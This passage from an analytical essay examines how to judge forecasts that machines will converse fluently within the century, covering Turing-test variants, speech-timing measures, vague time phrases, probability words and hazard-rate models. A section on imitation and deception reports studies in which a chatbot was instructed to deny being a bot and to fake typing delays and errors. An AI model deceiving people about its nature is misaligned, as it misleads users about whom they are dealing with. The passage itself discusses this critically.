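Tying a forecast to one contest is also risky because the contest may end before the forecast can be settled. The Metaculus question *When will the Loebner Prize award a silver medal for an AI* closed with the result "Ambiguous", presumably because there was no longer a prize to award.

In the long, informed, adversarial test on Metaculus, "long" means at least two consecutive hours of communication with the judges. "Informed" means that all the judges and human confederates (the site's word for foils) have an expert understanding of current AI and how it fails. "Adversarial" means that the judges do their best to unmask the machine and the confederates do their best to show that they are human. The test can use any medium that allows natural language. The question resolves when someone publishes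 a credible report of a pass, whoever organised the test, and the site's administrators decide whether the test was good enough.

The pass mark is more lenient than the rest of the definition. At least half the judges must rate the machine as more human than at least a fifth of the confederates. With one confederate, half the judges must rate the machine above that person, which is the result expected from guessing. With five confederates, half the judges only have to rate it above one of them. Judges who could not tell the six candidates apart would rank the machine last one time in six, but the machine passes even if half the judges rank it last, three times as often as chance would predict. Adding confederates therefore makes the test easier. The Kurzweil–Kapor ranking is stricter in this respect, since the computer has to match two of the three foils.

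| Test | Judges | Conversation | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turing's 1950 forecast | "Average" interrogators | Typed, five minutes | At most 70% of identifications correct |
| Loebner silver medal | Half AI experts in 1998 | Typed, 5 to 25 minutes | Half the judges fooled |
| Loebner gold medal | Same panel in outline | Sound and vision as well as text | Never clearly defined |
| Kurzweil–Kapor bet | Three, with no expertise required | Typed, two hours per candidate | Two judges fooled, and a median rank at least equal to that of two foils |
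| Metaculus long test | All AI experts | Any medium with natural language, at least two hours | Half the judges rate it more human than a fifth of the confederates |

### Measuring spoken conversation

Most human conversation is spoken, but a machine could win Kurzweil's bet without speaking. A talking machine needs a convincing voice and the right timing.

Turn-taking is how speakers pass the conversation back and forth, usually without anyone announcing whose turn it is. To measure it, an experimenter records each speaker on a separate channel and marks when every stretch of speech starts and stops. The experimenter can then count how many changes of speaker happen after a short gap, with a slight overlap, or only after an awkward silence, and compare the machine's pattern with that of two people discussing the same subjects.

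Response delay is the time between the end of one speaker's last word and the start of the other's reply. If a caller stops speaking at 10.0 seconds and the machine starts at 10.7, the delay is 700 milliseconds. By comparison, Li and colleagues left 180 to 230 milliseconds between turns when they assembled synthetic dialogues meant to sound human. A useful report gives the longest delays as well as the median, because a single four-second silence among nine quick replies barely changes the median but might well reveal that the speaker is a machine. The experimenter should also measure the delay where the listener hears the reply, so that it includes any network delay.

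An interruption happens when someone starts talking before the other person has finished and takes over the turn. People often say "mm-hm" while someone else is talking to show that they are listening, so an experimenter might count an overlap as an interruption only if it makes the first speaker stop. The experimenter then counts how often the machine cuts in on someone who has only paused for breath, and times how long the machine keeps talking after a person cuts in on it.

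Li and colleagues' test leaves nearly all of this out. They recorded volunteers talking with nine speech systems, mostly for 20 to 60 seconds. They compared these with recordings of people talking to each other, but dropped many that contained interruptions because many of the systems could not yet imitate interruptions. They also evened out the gaps between turns, partly to remove the effects of network delays. These were sensible ways to compare voices and words fairly, but a system could pass such a test and still be frustrating to talk to on the phone. The listeners also could not ask the systems anything themselves.

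The test gives some reason to expect fluent text before fluent speech. Li and colleagues had people rate the recordings from 1 to 5 on 18 features of human-like conversation. The systems came close to people on logical coherence and on remembering what had been said. They did much worse on rhythm, stress and the small imperfections of speech, such as "um" and the sound of breathing. The systems all date from 2025 or earlier, so the gap may already have changed.

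### The objection that imitation rewards deception

Jason Hutchens, who programmed the 1996 Loebner Prize winner, later wrote an article called "How to pass the Turing test by cheating". The University of St Andrews' *The problem with the Loebner Prize* quotes him as saying that the imitation game is an inadequate test of intelligence because "it relies solely on the ability to fool people", which can be very easy.

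The way researchers prepare machines for these tests gives the objection some support. When Temtsin and colleagues were choosing a chatbot, they asked the candidates "Are you a bot?" and disqualified any that said yes. They then instructed the one they chose to deny being a robot, to wait before answering as if it were thinking and typing, and to make frequent grammatical errors. The delays and errors hid that it could write faster and more correctly than people. Li and colleagues threw out recordings in which a system revealed what it was. Both studies therefore excluded machines' admissions of what they were, instead of giving them low scores.

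The scoring also cannot measure whether a machine converses better than a person. Rahimov, Zamler and Azaria (2025) argue in *The Turing Test is More Relevant Than Ever* that a perfect imitator should fool judges exactly 50% of the time. They also argue that a higher score shows that the experimenters did something wrong, which is slightly too strong, because a machine could score 60% in a well-run test by matching the judges' mistaken ideas about how people type. That score would not mean that the machine conversed better than a person.

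The main defence of indistinguishability as a standard is that it can at least be checked. Suppose an experimenter asks a hundred people to rate the conversation of an openly artificial machine, and it averages eight out of ten. Someone still has to decide whether eight counts as fluent. The raters may also have scored the machine lower because it was a machine, or higher because they were impressed that a machine could talk at all. In an imitation test, the judges compare the machine with a hidden person without knowing which is which, so nobody has to define good conversation in advance.

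Rahimov and colleagues add that deception gets harder as the test gets richer. They compared the same models in a two-minute chat with one partner and in a five-minute test with a person and a machine side by side, where the tester and the human partner both earned a bonus if the tester correctly identified which was which. An off-the-shelf model could pass the first test but not the second. A machine may get through two minutes with a few jokes and evasions, but to seem able to discuss whatever subjects the judge chooses for two hours, it more or less has to discuss them.

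This reply fails if the machine can choose a character who is not expected to converse well. Shieber recalls how the computer scientist John McCarthy parodied a claim that a program had successfully imitated a paranoid patient. McCarthy described an electric typewriter that modelled "infantile autism" by sitting and humming whatever one typed, and said that experts could not tell its transcripts from real ones. Shieber and Kurzweil both make a similar complaint that judges forgave a chatbot claiming to be a thirteen-year-old with imperfect English for answers they would not have accepted from a fluent adult. A criterion can close this loophole by requiring every candidate to play a fluent adult.

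The remaining objection is that a machine may fail an imitation test only because it is too honest or too knowledgeable, although passing a demanding one is good evidence of fluency. Judges who rely on these tests will therefore tend to date fluency too late. This matters for the sample sentence only if the delay runs past 2100, but it could lead judges to mark a correct forecast of a particular year as wrong.

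### Three criteria for the sample sentence

Each criterion below is met if any computer program succeeds at it by the end of 2100. The program's makers may instruct it to pose as a person for the test, even if the version they sell always discloses that it is a machine.

- The weak criterion keeps the standard of Turing's forecast: at least 30% of at least 100 ordinary adults mistake the program for a hidden person after five minutes of typed conversation. The five minutes cover both players, any one language will do, and the program may play any character it likes, including a child.

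- The middling criterion requires near-equality with people in text. At least 200 ordinary adults converse by typing with the program and a hidden person side by side, on any subject and in one language, for up to 30 minutes. Judges may decide earlier if they are ready. The program and the hidden person both present themselves as adults fluent in that language, and the judge and the hidden person earn a bonus if the judge is right. At least 45% of the judges choose wrongly.

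- The strict criterion requires everything in the middling one, and also success in live speech. The judges are experts in AI and its weaknesses, and each has two hours of conversation with every candidate. Nobody edits out interruptions or adjusts the delays. At least 45% of at least 200 judges choose wrongly in each of five languages from different language families, and the public can buy or use a version of the same system.

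The middling criterion allows 30 minutes, which should be as long as most judges want, since Temtsin and colleagues estimate that about 23 minutes would cover 90% of games with a computer. The pass mark is 45% rather than 50% because a perfect imitator would fall below 50% nearly half the time by chance. With 200 judges, a perfect imitator has about a 93% chance of reaching 45%, while a program that fools 35% of judges in the long run has about a 1 in 500 chance.

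A program that meets the middling criterion also counts as meeting the weak one, and the strict criterion includes the middling one by definition. So for any year *t*

P(weak by *t*) ≥ P(middling by *t*) ≥ P(strict by *t*).

A judge who can use only one criterion should probably choose the middle one. Few people in 2001 would have called a machine fluent because it had passed for a child for five minutes, and the speaker did not promise a machine that conversed in five languages or was on sale. The choice is most open to doubt on whether the machine must speak, since many listeners would have imagined one that talks aloud.

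## Reading the time phrase

After defining the event, a judge still has to work out what the speaker claimed about its date. In *Human-Level AI Is Right Around the Corner* (2017), IEEE Spectrum asked a group of technologists when computers would be as capable as the brain, and their answers took many forms. Kurzweil answered "by 2029", and Martine Rothblatt, who founded a transhumanist movement, answered "In the 21st century". Hanson said "Within a century or so" if engineers manage to emulate brains, and two to four centuries if not. The roboticist Rodney Brooks said "Not in our lifetimes", and the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber said "Soon". If no such computer ever appears, Kurzweil and Rothblatt will be wrong on known dates and Brooks will be right, but Schmidhuber's answer sets no deadline by which to judge it.

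### What would prove each phrase wrong

*T* is the year in which machines first become fluent, or infinity if they never do. A deadline claim such as "within this century" is true if *T* ≤ 2100. Fluency in 2030 would prove the speaker of the sample sentence right, but nobody can prove the speaker wrong until the end of 2100. "By 2100" means the same thing if it includes the whole of that year.

A rolling window is a span counted from the moment of speaking, such as "within a hundred years". Said on the first day of 2001, that phrase sets the same deadline as "within this century", the end of 2100, but the two deadlines differ if the phrases are said a day later. A rolling window is equivalent to a deadline for anyone who knows when the forecast was made, but it can mislead when people repeat it without its date. If an expert said "within twenty years" at the start of 1990, the time ran out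 at the end of 2009, but a reader who finds the remark in an undated article in 2005 may think there are still twenty years to go. A judge should therefore replace the span with a calendar date straight away.

A point estimate, such as "in about a hundred years", gives a single date that may be too early or too late. The word "about" leaves the allowed error unclear. If 110 years is close enough, it is hard to see why 111 should not be, and the same reasoning applies to every later year. The judge has to choose a tolerance, preferably before looking at the outcome. A tolerance of a quarter either way would allow any year from 2076 to 2125.

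The verb matters too. Someone who says that fluent machines will *arrive* in about a hundred years is wrong if they arrive in 2030. But Turing wrote that in about fifty years' time "it will be possible" to program a good player, which describes the situation around 2000. If someone had programmed one in 1980, it would still have been possible in 2000, and Turing would have been right. His forecast is probably best treated as a deadline claim with an approximate deadline, although his calculation about the sixty programmers suggests that he expected the work to take most of the fifty years.

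A not-before claim is false only if the event happens before the stated time. "Not in my lifetime" is true if *T* is later than the year in which the speaker dies, so the length of the forecast depends on how long the speaker lives. A speaker who lives to a hundred has taken a much bigger risk than one who dies two years after making the claim. In his 2017 answer, Brooks added that machines recognisably as intelligent and conscious as people were "well over 100 years" away, so a judge can use 2117 as the date. Not-before claims are also true if the event never happens, so someone who thinks machines will never be fluent and someone who expects fluent machines in 2101 can both say "not this century".

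Some time phrases give no date. "Soon" needs a latest date before anyone can test it, and "in the far future" needs an earliest one. Delay cannot prove a claim about the far future wrong, and if a fluent machine appeared 25 years after the claim, the speaker could reply that 25 years is a long time in computing.

The speaker's other remarks or the context sometimes show how far away a vague phrase like "the far future" is. If someone says computers will translate well within thirty years but real conversation belongs to the far future, they have put conversation more than thirty years away, and a judge can treat the remark as a not-before claim. RAND's charts squeezed together the years after 2020, so a reader in 1964 might have taken the far future to begin about 56 years ahead. "Decades away" is a little more definite. The plural implies at least two decades, and the phrase suggests less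 than a century, because a speaker who expected to wait 150 years would more naturally talk of centuries.

The table assumes that each speaker spoke at the start of 2001.

| Phrase | Kind of claim | True if | When it can be proved wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Within this century", "by 2100" | Deadline claim | *T* ≤ 2100 | At the end of 2100 |
| "Within a hundred years" | Rolling window | *T* ≤ 2100 | At the end of 2100 |
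| "In about a hundred years" | Point estimate, with a tolerance of a quarter | 2076 ≤ *T* ≤ 2125 | On arrival if that is before 2076, otherwise at the end of 2125 |
| "Not in my lifetime" | Not-before claim | *T* is after the speaker's death | At any time while the speaker is alive |
| "Decades away" | No date, but a minimum of twenty years on a literal reading | *T* ≥ 2021 | At any time before 2021 |
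| "In the far future" | No date | Unknown | Never, unless the context gives a minimum distance |

### How "this century" shrinks

The time allowed by "in the 21st century" depends on when the forecast is made. The sample sentence allowed a hundred years at the start of 2001, and about 83 years were left when Rothblatt said "In the 21st century" in 2017. If repeated, the sample sentence allows 74 years at the end of 2026 and ten at the end of 2090. "Within a hundred years" always allows a hundred, so a forecast that uses it at the end of 2026 has until the end of 2126, 26 years after the century ends.

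The speakers of 2001 and 2026 therefore agree on the deadline but not on how long the job might take, so an article that lists them as agreeing is only partly right. Unless something has happened since 2001 to bring the event nearer, the later speaker needs to be more confident about the pace of research to say the same words.

People also disagree about whether the century ends with 2099, the last year that begins with "20", or with 2100. This matters for judging the sample sentence only if machines first become fluent during 2100.

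### Whether "within this century" means "not soon"

If machines had become fluent in 2004, the sample sentence would have been true. But many people who heard it in 2001 would have felt misled, because they thought the speaker meant that fluent machines were a long way off.

The philosopher Paul Grice's maxim of quantity explains this feeling. Speakers are supposed to give as much information as their listeners need, so someone who expected fluent machines by 2010 should have said "within ten years". *Dimensions of uncertainty communication* (Teigen, 2022) reviews experiments on one-sided limits, such as "at least" and "less than", and uses the maxim to explain why people expect the true value to be near the stated limit. If listeners treat dates the same way, "within this century" will make them think of the later part of the century.

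One-sided limits have another effect that partly offsets this one. Teigen points out that "more than 100 people" suggests a crowd while "less than 200" suggests a disappointing turnout, although both could describe an audience of 150. If machines became fluent in 2075, a speaker in 2001 could truthfully have said either "within a hundred years" or "more than fifty years away". The first sounds like a promise that fluent machines are coming, and the second like a warning to be patient. "Within this century" may therefore make the event sound close to someone who had assumed it would never happen, and distant to someone who had expected it next year. Teigen's examples are about crowd sizes, and it is a guess that people read dates decades away the same way.

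*Heavy Tails and the Shape of Modified Numerals* applies a more exact account to phrases such as "more than 3" and "about 4". A listener starts with some idea of how likely each possibility is and revises it after hearing the phrase, so the phrase makes some possibilities more likely and others less likely without simply ruling them in or out. For the sample sentence, the listener's reasoning would be

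P(belief | words) ∝ P(belief) × P(words | belief),

where "belief" is the date the speaker privately expects. Suppose the listener thinks it equally likely that the speaker expects fluent machines around 2015, 2045 or 2085. The listener also guesses that a speaker with the earliest date in mind would choose the words "within this century" only 10% of the time, because "within twenty years" would be more helpful, and that the chances for the other two dates are 30% and 60%. After hearing the sentence, the listener gives the three dates probabilities of 10%, 30% and 60%. "Not soon" has become likelier, but the speaker may still have had 2015 in mind.

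The inference depends on who chose the century as the limit. If an interviewer had asked, "Will machines be fluent within this century?", a speaker with any of the three dates in mind would have said yes, so the listener could not have inferred which one. A speaker might also choose the phrase out of caution, or to contradict someone who had just said "never".

The speaker could also have added "and perhaps within ten years" without contradiction, so "not soon" cannot be part of the sentence's literal meaning. A judge should mark the sentence true however early the event comes. The implied "not soon" is still some evidence of what the speaker expected, and the judge can note it separately, along with the question the speaker was answering.

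### Experiments on vague time words

Nobody seems to have measured how far ahead people think "the far future" begins, but there are good measurements for phrases about the past. *A Factorized Probabilistic Model of the Semantics of Vague Temporal Adverbials* (Kenneweg, Deigmöller and colleagues, 2025) is based on data from an online survey of native English speakers. Participants read, for example, that Tom's birthday was one day ago, and rated how well the statement "Tom had his birthday recently" applied. The survey covered "just", "recently", "some time ago" and "long time ago", with six events ranging from brushing one's teeth to getting married and seven lengths of time for each event. A hundred people rated each event, which produced 16,800 ratings.

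People's readings depended heavily on the event. Kenneweg and colleagues modelled this in two steps. They first convert the time since an event into a number between 0.5 and 1, using a timescale σ that belongs to the event, and then work out how close that number is to the typical value for the time word. The timescale is about 16 hours for brushing one's teeth and about 4.4 years for getting married. For "long time ago", the typical value is 1 and the spread around it is 0.23, so the predicted rating after a time *t* is

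exp(−½ ((Φ(*t*/σ) − 1) / 0.23)²),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. This reaches the middle of the rating scale when *t* is about 0.61σ. According to the model, "a long time ago" therefore starts to fit after nine or ten hours for brushing one's teeth, and after about two years and eight months for a wedding.

The model has only 14 fitted numbers, one for each event and two for each time word. Kenneweg and colleagues compared it with a model that fits a separate curve to each of the 24 combinations, using 48 numbers, and found that the two predicted the ratings about equally well. This suggests that "a long time ago" has a fairly stable meaning, which people scale up or down to suit the event.

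If "in the far future" works similarly, a judge needs to know the timescale of the event, and fluent machines have no obvious one. Earlier research that Kenneweg and colleagues cite links the timescale to how long an event lasts and how often it occurs. People know roughly how often they brush their teeth, but a new invention happens once. One listener might compare fluent machines with new telephone models, which appear every year, and another with the invention of writing. They could understand the phrase in the same way and still disagree by centuries about when the far future begins.

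### Two ways of turning a phrase into a date

To compare hundreds of predictions, researchers have to reduce each one to a number or two and decide how to treat "within". Armstrong and Sotala (2012), in *How We're Predicting AI*, used a collection of 257 predictions about AI, 95 of which included a timeline for human-level AI. Stuart Armstrong gave each of the 95 a single "median" date. If the predictor gave a range, he took its midpoint, rounded down to a whole year, and if the predictor gave a year with a 50% chance, he took that year. If someone predicted only partial AI or superintelligent AI by some date, he used that date unadjusted.

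Armstrong had no fixed rule for "within thirty years" or "during this century", because he could not tell from the words whether the predictor meant a range or an end date. He read extracts from the sources and made a judgement each time. In *AI timeline prediction data*, the post that released the collection, he invited other people to make their own estimates, offered them a copy without his dates, and told them to settle their criteria in advance. Converting a phrase into a year hides how rough the original was. The collection includes Armstrong's own prediction, made in 2007, of AI in 2207, which he no longer stood by. That year looks precise, but it is exactly two centuries after he made the prediction, so he was probably thinking of a round number.

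AI Impacts recoded the collection with two dates instead of one. Its *MIRI AI Predictions Dataset* defines the "minimum probable year" as the earliest year at which a statement implies that AI is more likely than not to exist, and the "maximum improbable year" as the latest year at which the statement implies that AI is less likely than not to exist. Many statements give only one of these. For example, a person who disagrees that human-level AI will exist in 2050 gives a maximum improbable year of 2050 but no minimum probable year. Someone who predicts AI in about 2045 gives 2045 for both.

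The next table shows both methods applied to three statements about fluent machines. In it, a hundred years from the start of 2001 runs through the end of 2100, and a hundred years from the end of 2026 runs through the end of 2126.

| Statement | When said | Armstrong's date if it is a range | Armstrong's date if it is a single date | AI Impacts' minimum probable year | AI Impacts' maximum improbable year |
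|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "In about 100 years" | Start of 2001 | Does not apply | 2100 | 2100 | 2100 |
| "Within 100 years" | Start of 2001 | 2050 | 2100 | 2100 | None |
| Sample sentence | Start of 2001 | 2050 | 2100 | 2100 | None |
| "In about 100 years" | End of 2026 | Does not apply | 2126 | 2126 | 2126 |
| "Within 100 years" | End of 2026 | 2076 | 2126 | 2126 | None |
| Sample sentence | End of 2026 | 2063 | 2100 | 2100 | None |

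For the sample sentence in 2001, Armstrong's method gives either the midpoint, 2050, or the deadline, 2100, depending on how the judge interprets "within". AI Impacts objects that people who say "in about 100 years" and "within about 100 years" probably do not mean dates fifty years apart. The midpoint also depends on when the speaker says the sentence, even if the deadline stays the same. Someone who says it in 2001 and again at the end of 2026 appears to have moved their forecast for fluent machines from 2050 to 2063.

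AI Impacts' method avoids this, but its dates are easy to misread. In its own example, a person who says that AI will "obviously exist before 3000AD" is recorded as 3000. That person may well expect AI this century. The date in a statement also often comes from the question. If someone who thinks AI is likely by 2020 is asked only about 2060, the data will show 2060.

The two dates are best understood as limits on the speaker's median year. If a statement has both,

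maximum improbable year ≤ median year ≤ minimum probable year.

For "in about 100 years", the lower and upper limits are both 2100. The sample sentence has just an upper limit, so a judge can conclude only that the speaker's median year was 2100 or earlier. Armstrong's 2050 may be a sensible guess at where in that span the median lies, but the speaker didn't give that year.

The choice noticeably affects the results for the collection as a whole. AI Impacts removed duplicates, summaries of surveys and some other entries, and added a few predictions, which left 65. Armstrong's dates for these predictions have a median of 2030, while the median is 2037 for the minimum probable years and 2033 for the maximum improbable years. The means are further apart, at 2046 for Armstrong's dates and 2067 for both of AI Impacts', but AI Impacts warns that a few extreme predictions dominate them. The comparison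 is slightly inexact because a statement that supplies only one of AI Impacts' dates is missing from the figures for the other.

Neither method can do anything with "the far future" unless the coder makes up a date for it.

### Brooks's dated labels

A forecaster can save later coders this trouble by saying which kind of claim each date is. On 1 January 2018 Brooks published a long list of predictions about self-driving cars, AI and robotics, and space travel, and promised to review them every year until 2050, when he will be 95. He labelled a prediction "BY" a year if he expected the event by then, and "NET" if he expected it no earlier than that year. His third label, "NIML", stands for "not in my lifetime", which he defined as not until after 1 January 2050. Because that date is fixed, whether a NIML prediction is correct does not depend on when Brooks dies.

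One of his later reviews, *predictions scorecard*, gives the rules for marking them. A "BY 2018" prediction is right if the event happened in 2018, and a "NET 2019" prediction is right if it did not happen in 2018 or earlier. When the years are adjacent like this, exactly one of the two predictions is therefore right for any event.

The reviews also show how little we can learn from a not-before claim. Brooks predicted that electric cars would reach 30% of US car sales no earlier than 2027. In *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions*, Brooks (2026) puts the 2025 share at less than 8.5%. He counts the prediction as right and, without contradiction, calls the date "probably wildly optimistic". He also now thinks he was much too hopeful about people living on Mars, but expects to mark those predictions as "not wrong" in the 2030s because he labelled them "no earlier than".

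He took a greater risk when he combined two labels. He predicted that tourist flights to the edge of space would run more than once a week no earlier than 2022 and by 2026. By July 2026 neither of the two companies in the business was flying tourists, so he was right about the earliest date and wrong about the latest.

In that July review, Brooks marked seven predictions, dated 2026 to 2028, as much as 18 months early because he saw no chance of the events happening before their dates. This left 19 predictions open, none dated before 2030 and five marked "not in my lifetime". His early verdicts will very probably stand, but strictly they are new forecasts about the next year and a half. The review also seems to contain a copying error, since the 2018 list put the first driverless taxi service in a major US city, with restrictions on place and weather, at no earlier than 2022, but the 2026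 table has 2021.

The prediction closest to the sample sentence concerns a conversational agent that keeps track of long-term context and doesn't easily fall into recognisable, repeated patterns. Brooks dated a laboratory demonstration "NET 2023" and deployed systems "2025", with no qualifier. He expected deployment to follow quickly because people already had devices such as the Amazon Echo in their homes. A two-year gap is very short by the standards he now uses. In *Four Time Scales for Technology Development and Deployment*, he writes that software typically takes twenty years or more to spread widely, and that people confuse the speed of research with the speed of adoption.

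His yearly comments on the item appear in *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01*. At the start of 2024 he thought half of it had happened. People could talk aloud to ChatGPT, and it did not fall into recognisable patterns, but it had no lasting memory beyond the current conversation. In January 2026 he wrote, "I was too optimistic." He thought an agent based on a language model would need some separate form of memory for past events, and probably continuous updating of the model, and that this work still had some way to go.

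If we accept his view that the event had not happened by the end of 2025, the verdict depends on how we read the unlabelled date "2025". The prediction was right if he meant "no earlier than 2025" and wrong if he meant "by 2025" or "in 2025". Both dates in the neighbouring entry on delivery robots are marked "NET" (no earlier than), so he may have left the label out by mistake, but his talk of a fast track to deployment sounds more like a promise that the systems would come. His admission of optimism doesn't show which he meant, because he says the same about "no earlier than" predictions that he marks as right. The label was still missing in July 2026, eight and a half years after he first posted the list.

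## Turning the wording into probabilities

The sample sentence sets a deadline at the end of 2100, but the speaker did not say how likely machines were to meet it. Few people plan a century ahead, so someone acting on the forecast would also want to know the chance of fluent machines by an earlier date, such as 2030. A judge can roughly estimate the probability for 2100 from the speaker's wording, but estimating it for 2030 also requires an assumption about how the chance increases over the century.

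### Kent's scale of confidence words

In March 1951 a US intelligence report concluded that an attack on Yugoslavia that year "should be considered a serious possibility". Sherman Kent recalls in *Words of Estimative Probability* (1964) that a State Department official asked him a few days later what odds this meant. Kent had meant about 65%, but the official and his staff had assumed something much lower. Kent then asked his colleagues on the Board of National Estimates, who had all agreed to the sentence, what odds they had meant, and their answers ranged from 20% to 80%.

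Kent and a colleague, Max Foster, responded by drawing up a scale. They began with 11 phrases, but their evidence was too poor to justify such fine distinctions, so the second version had five.

| Phrase | Probability | Margin either way |
|---|---|---|
| Almost certain | 93% | About 6 points |
| Probable | 75% | About 12 points |
| Chances about even | 50% | About 10 points |
| Probably not | 30% | About 10 points |
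| Almost certainly not | 7% | About 5 points |

Kent treated "likely" and "we believe" as synonyms for "probable". He kept "possible", "could", "may" and "might" off the scale. He wanted writers to use these words only for important events that were neither certain nor impossible and whose odds they could not estimate, and never to strengthen them with a word like "serious". He departed slightly from the scale himself when he told readers to take "unlikely", which belongs with "probably not" at 30%, as about one chance in four.

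Some of Kent's colleagues laughed at the scale and others attacked it, and he dropped the idea of printing it in every report. Other organisations have since adopted different scales. Teigen compares three of them. "Likely" means 66–90% to the European Food Safety Authority (EFSA), 66–100% to the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) and 60–90% to NATO. A judge can use one of these scales to turn a forecast's wording into a probability only if the forecaster was following it, and people predicting the future of computers rarely follow any.

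### How far readers disagree

David Wark's *The Definition of Some Estimative Expressions* describes a survey of 240 intelligence analysts and 63 policy officers. They gave each of 41 expressions a probability in steps of ten percentage points, or marked it "Not Applicable". Wark counted a consensus if at least 70% of respondents came within ten points of the most common answer. "Likely" easily met that standard among the analysts, 83% of whom chose something from 60% to 80%, with 70% the most common answer. "Serious possibility" did not, because only 49% of the analysts were within ten points of the most common answer. The policy officers tended to give lower numbers than the analysts, so they probably read intelligence reports as less confident than the writers intended.

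Wark's standard is generous enough that an analyst who reads "likely" as 60% and another who reads it as 80% both fall within the consensus, though the first is giving odds of three to two and the second four to one. Still, the middle of the range seems stable. *Probing neural language models for understanding of words of estimative probability* (2022) reproduces the results of a 2015 survey in which the median reading of "likely" was again 70%.

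Wintle, Fraser and colleagues (2019), in *Verbal probabilities*, tested whether printed definitions help. In their study, 924 members of the public read eight statements from US intelligence reports and gave the lowest, best and highest probability they thought the writers meant. One group saw only the words, while another also saw the official range in brackets after each phrase, such as 55–80% for "likely". The other two groups could open a table of definitions or hover over the phrase to see its range, but only about half of them said they did so or were recorded doing it.

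Wintle and colleagues scored each answer by dividing the overlap between the reader's range and the official one by the full span of the two. If a reader answers 1–15% and the official range is 5–20%, the overlap is 10 points out of 19, for a score of 53%. The average score was 32% for people who saw only words and 66% for those who also saw numbers in brackets. This measure is a bit harsh, because a reader who takes "likely" to mean 60–70% scores only 40% even though that whole range lies inside the official one. Readers' best estimates fell within the official range 59% of the time with words only and 82% of the time with numbers added.

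Readers also tend to interpret extreme phrases as less extreme than the writer intended. EFSA's *Guidance on Communication of Uncertainty in Scientific Assessments* reports that in studies of the IPCC's wording, people took high probabilities to be lower than intended and low ones to be higher. In health research, according to *Imprecision and Preferences in Interpretation of Verbal Probabilities in Health*, people took "very likely" to mean 84% on average, whereas the IPCC reserves it for 90% and above. A judge who relies on average readings may therefore make a bold forecaster look more cautious than they were.

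Experts discussing their own subject can use a word quite differently from other people. In *End user and forecaster interpretations of the European Avalanche Danger Scale*, a study of avalanche warnings in Scotland, 10 of 19 professional forecasters took "likely" to mean 50% or less. One thought "triggering is likely" meant avalanches on 8 slopes out of 100. The study suggests that some forecasters regard even a 10% chance of setting off an avalanche as high. An AI researcher surrounded by sceptics might likewise call fluent machines "likely" while giving them a 30% chance.

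The best evidence of what a forecaster meant by a word such as "likely" is how the same person used it elsewhere, especially next to a number. Several reviews cited in *Communicating uncertainty about facts, numbers and science* found that each person uses these words fairly consistently, even though people differ from one another. Other studies dispute this consistency because context has so much influence.

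Someone with hundreds of old predictions may want to use a language model to convert them. *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?* (2026) describes earlier research in which models interpreted probability words much as people do, but their prior knowledge about the statement distorted their answers. A model trained on text about today's chatbots might overstate the confidence expressed in a 1960s forecast of talking machines. It would be safer to replace the predicted event with something neutral before asking the model.

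### "Will" and "could"

The only sign of confidence in the sample sentence is the word "will". In Wark's survey, the most common reading of "will" was 100%, and 91% of the analysts and 91% of the policy officers answered 90% or 100%. But Teigen and Filkuková (2013), in *Can > Will*, found that ordinary speakers sometimes take "will" to mean that an outcome is certain, but more often only that it is probable.

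Their other experiments suggest why. Participants saw how long a set of laptop batteries had lasted, from 1.5 to 3.5 hours, and completed sentences about them. They typically wrote that a battery *will* last either 1.5 hours, which every battery reached, or 2.5 hours, the middle of the range. If people choose dates in the same way, one speaker might say "will be fluent by 2100" because they feel sure it will have happened by then, and another because they expect it around that time.

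Turing's 1950 forecast combined two signals of confidence, "I believe" and "it will be possible". Kent discussed this kind of doubling. If "we believe" and "likely" each mean 75%, multiplying them gives 56%, which he thought writers almost never intend, so he advised readers to ignore the introductory verb. Wark's respondents gave the verb some weight. When they saw the words alone, they most often rated "will" at 100% and "believe" at 70%. For a sentence of the form "We believe … will not be", the most common answer was 80%, and 76% of the analysts were within ten points of it. On that evidence, 70–90% is a fair range for Turing's confidence. That range would be too low if Turing, a mathematician writing in a philosophy journal, used "I believe" only to be polite.

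"Could" is much harder to convert. The most common answer in Wark's survey was 50%, but there was no consensus, and some people recorded at 50% may not have meant an even chance. Wark recorded each range as its midpoint, so an analyst who thought "could" covered everything from 10% to 90% would have been counted as answering 50%.

Juanchich, Teigen and Gourdon (2013), in *Top scores are possible, bottom scores are certain*, found a similar problem with "possible". They asked 43 Norwegian students what probability a speaker had in mind when saying "It is possible that the laptop battery will last 3 hours", and the answers averaged 52.6%. They showed 50 other people a chart of battery lives and asked them to complete "It is possible that the battery will last … hours". About three-quarters chose the longest time on the chart. In earlier experiments of this kind, only 5–10% of the batteries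 lasted that long.

A researcher who says that machines "could be fluent by 2040" may similarly be giving the earliest date they can defend and have a 5% chance in mind, while the audience assumes an even chance. People may not use "could" with dates as they do with battery lives, but the risk of misreading is large enough that a judge should not assign a probability to a "could" forecast unless the speaker gave odds elsewhere.

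### When the speaker gave no confidence

Many forecasts give only an event and a date. The judge should then assign a range of probabilities, because a survey average describes the typical reader and may be far from what the speaker believed.

For the sample sentence, 60–99% seems reasonable. The lower end is the bottom of Wark's range for "probably", and it suits a speaker who used "will" loosely. The upper end is below 100% because hardly anyone who thought about it would claim to be certain about a whole century of research. For convenience, the calculations below use a single figure of 90%, the bottom of Wark's range for "will". The judge should repeat any important calculation at 60% and at 99% to see whether the speaker's exact confidence matters. If the conclusion changes, the verdict should give both results.

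### From one probability to a distribution over years

The simplest way to fill in the years before 2100 is to assume a constant hazard rate. The hazard rate, *h*, is the chance per year that machines become fluent, given that they have not done so already. If it never changes, the chance that they are still not fluent after *t* years is exp(−*ht*), so

P(by *t*) = 1 − exp(−*ht*).

A 90% chance over the hundred years from the start of 2001 leaves a 10% chance that the event has not happened, so exp(−100*h*) = 0.1 and *h* is about 0.023, or 2.3% a year. The same formula gives a 21% chance within 10 years and 50% within 30, which would put the speaker's median year at 2031, seventy years before the deadline. Many people hearing "within this century" would have imagined a longer wait.

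A constant rate suits events such as the decay of an atom, which is no closer to happening after fifty years than it was at the start. Research accumulates, so the chance of success in a given year might grow. The speaker could instead have spread the 90% evenly over the century, at 0.9 percentage points a year, which gives a 9% chance within 10 years and 27% within 30. The hazard rate then rises from 0.9% in the first year to about 8% in 2100, because the same 0.9 points are divided by a shrinking probability that the event hasn't happened yet.

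If the hazard rate starts at zero and grows in proportion to time, the early chances are lower still, at 2% and 19%. The median year is 2055, almost the same as the even version's 2056, but the even version gives about four times the chance for the first decade. Knowing a forecaster's median year would therefore not be enough to work out the near-term chance either.

In the table, each row starts at the beginning of 2001.

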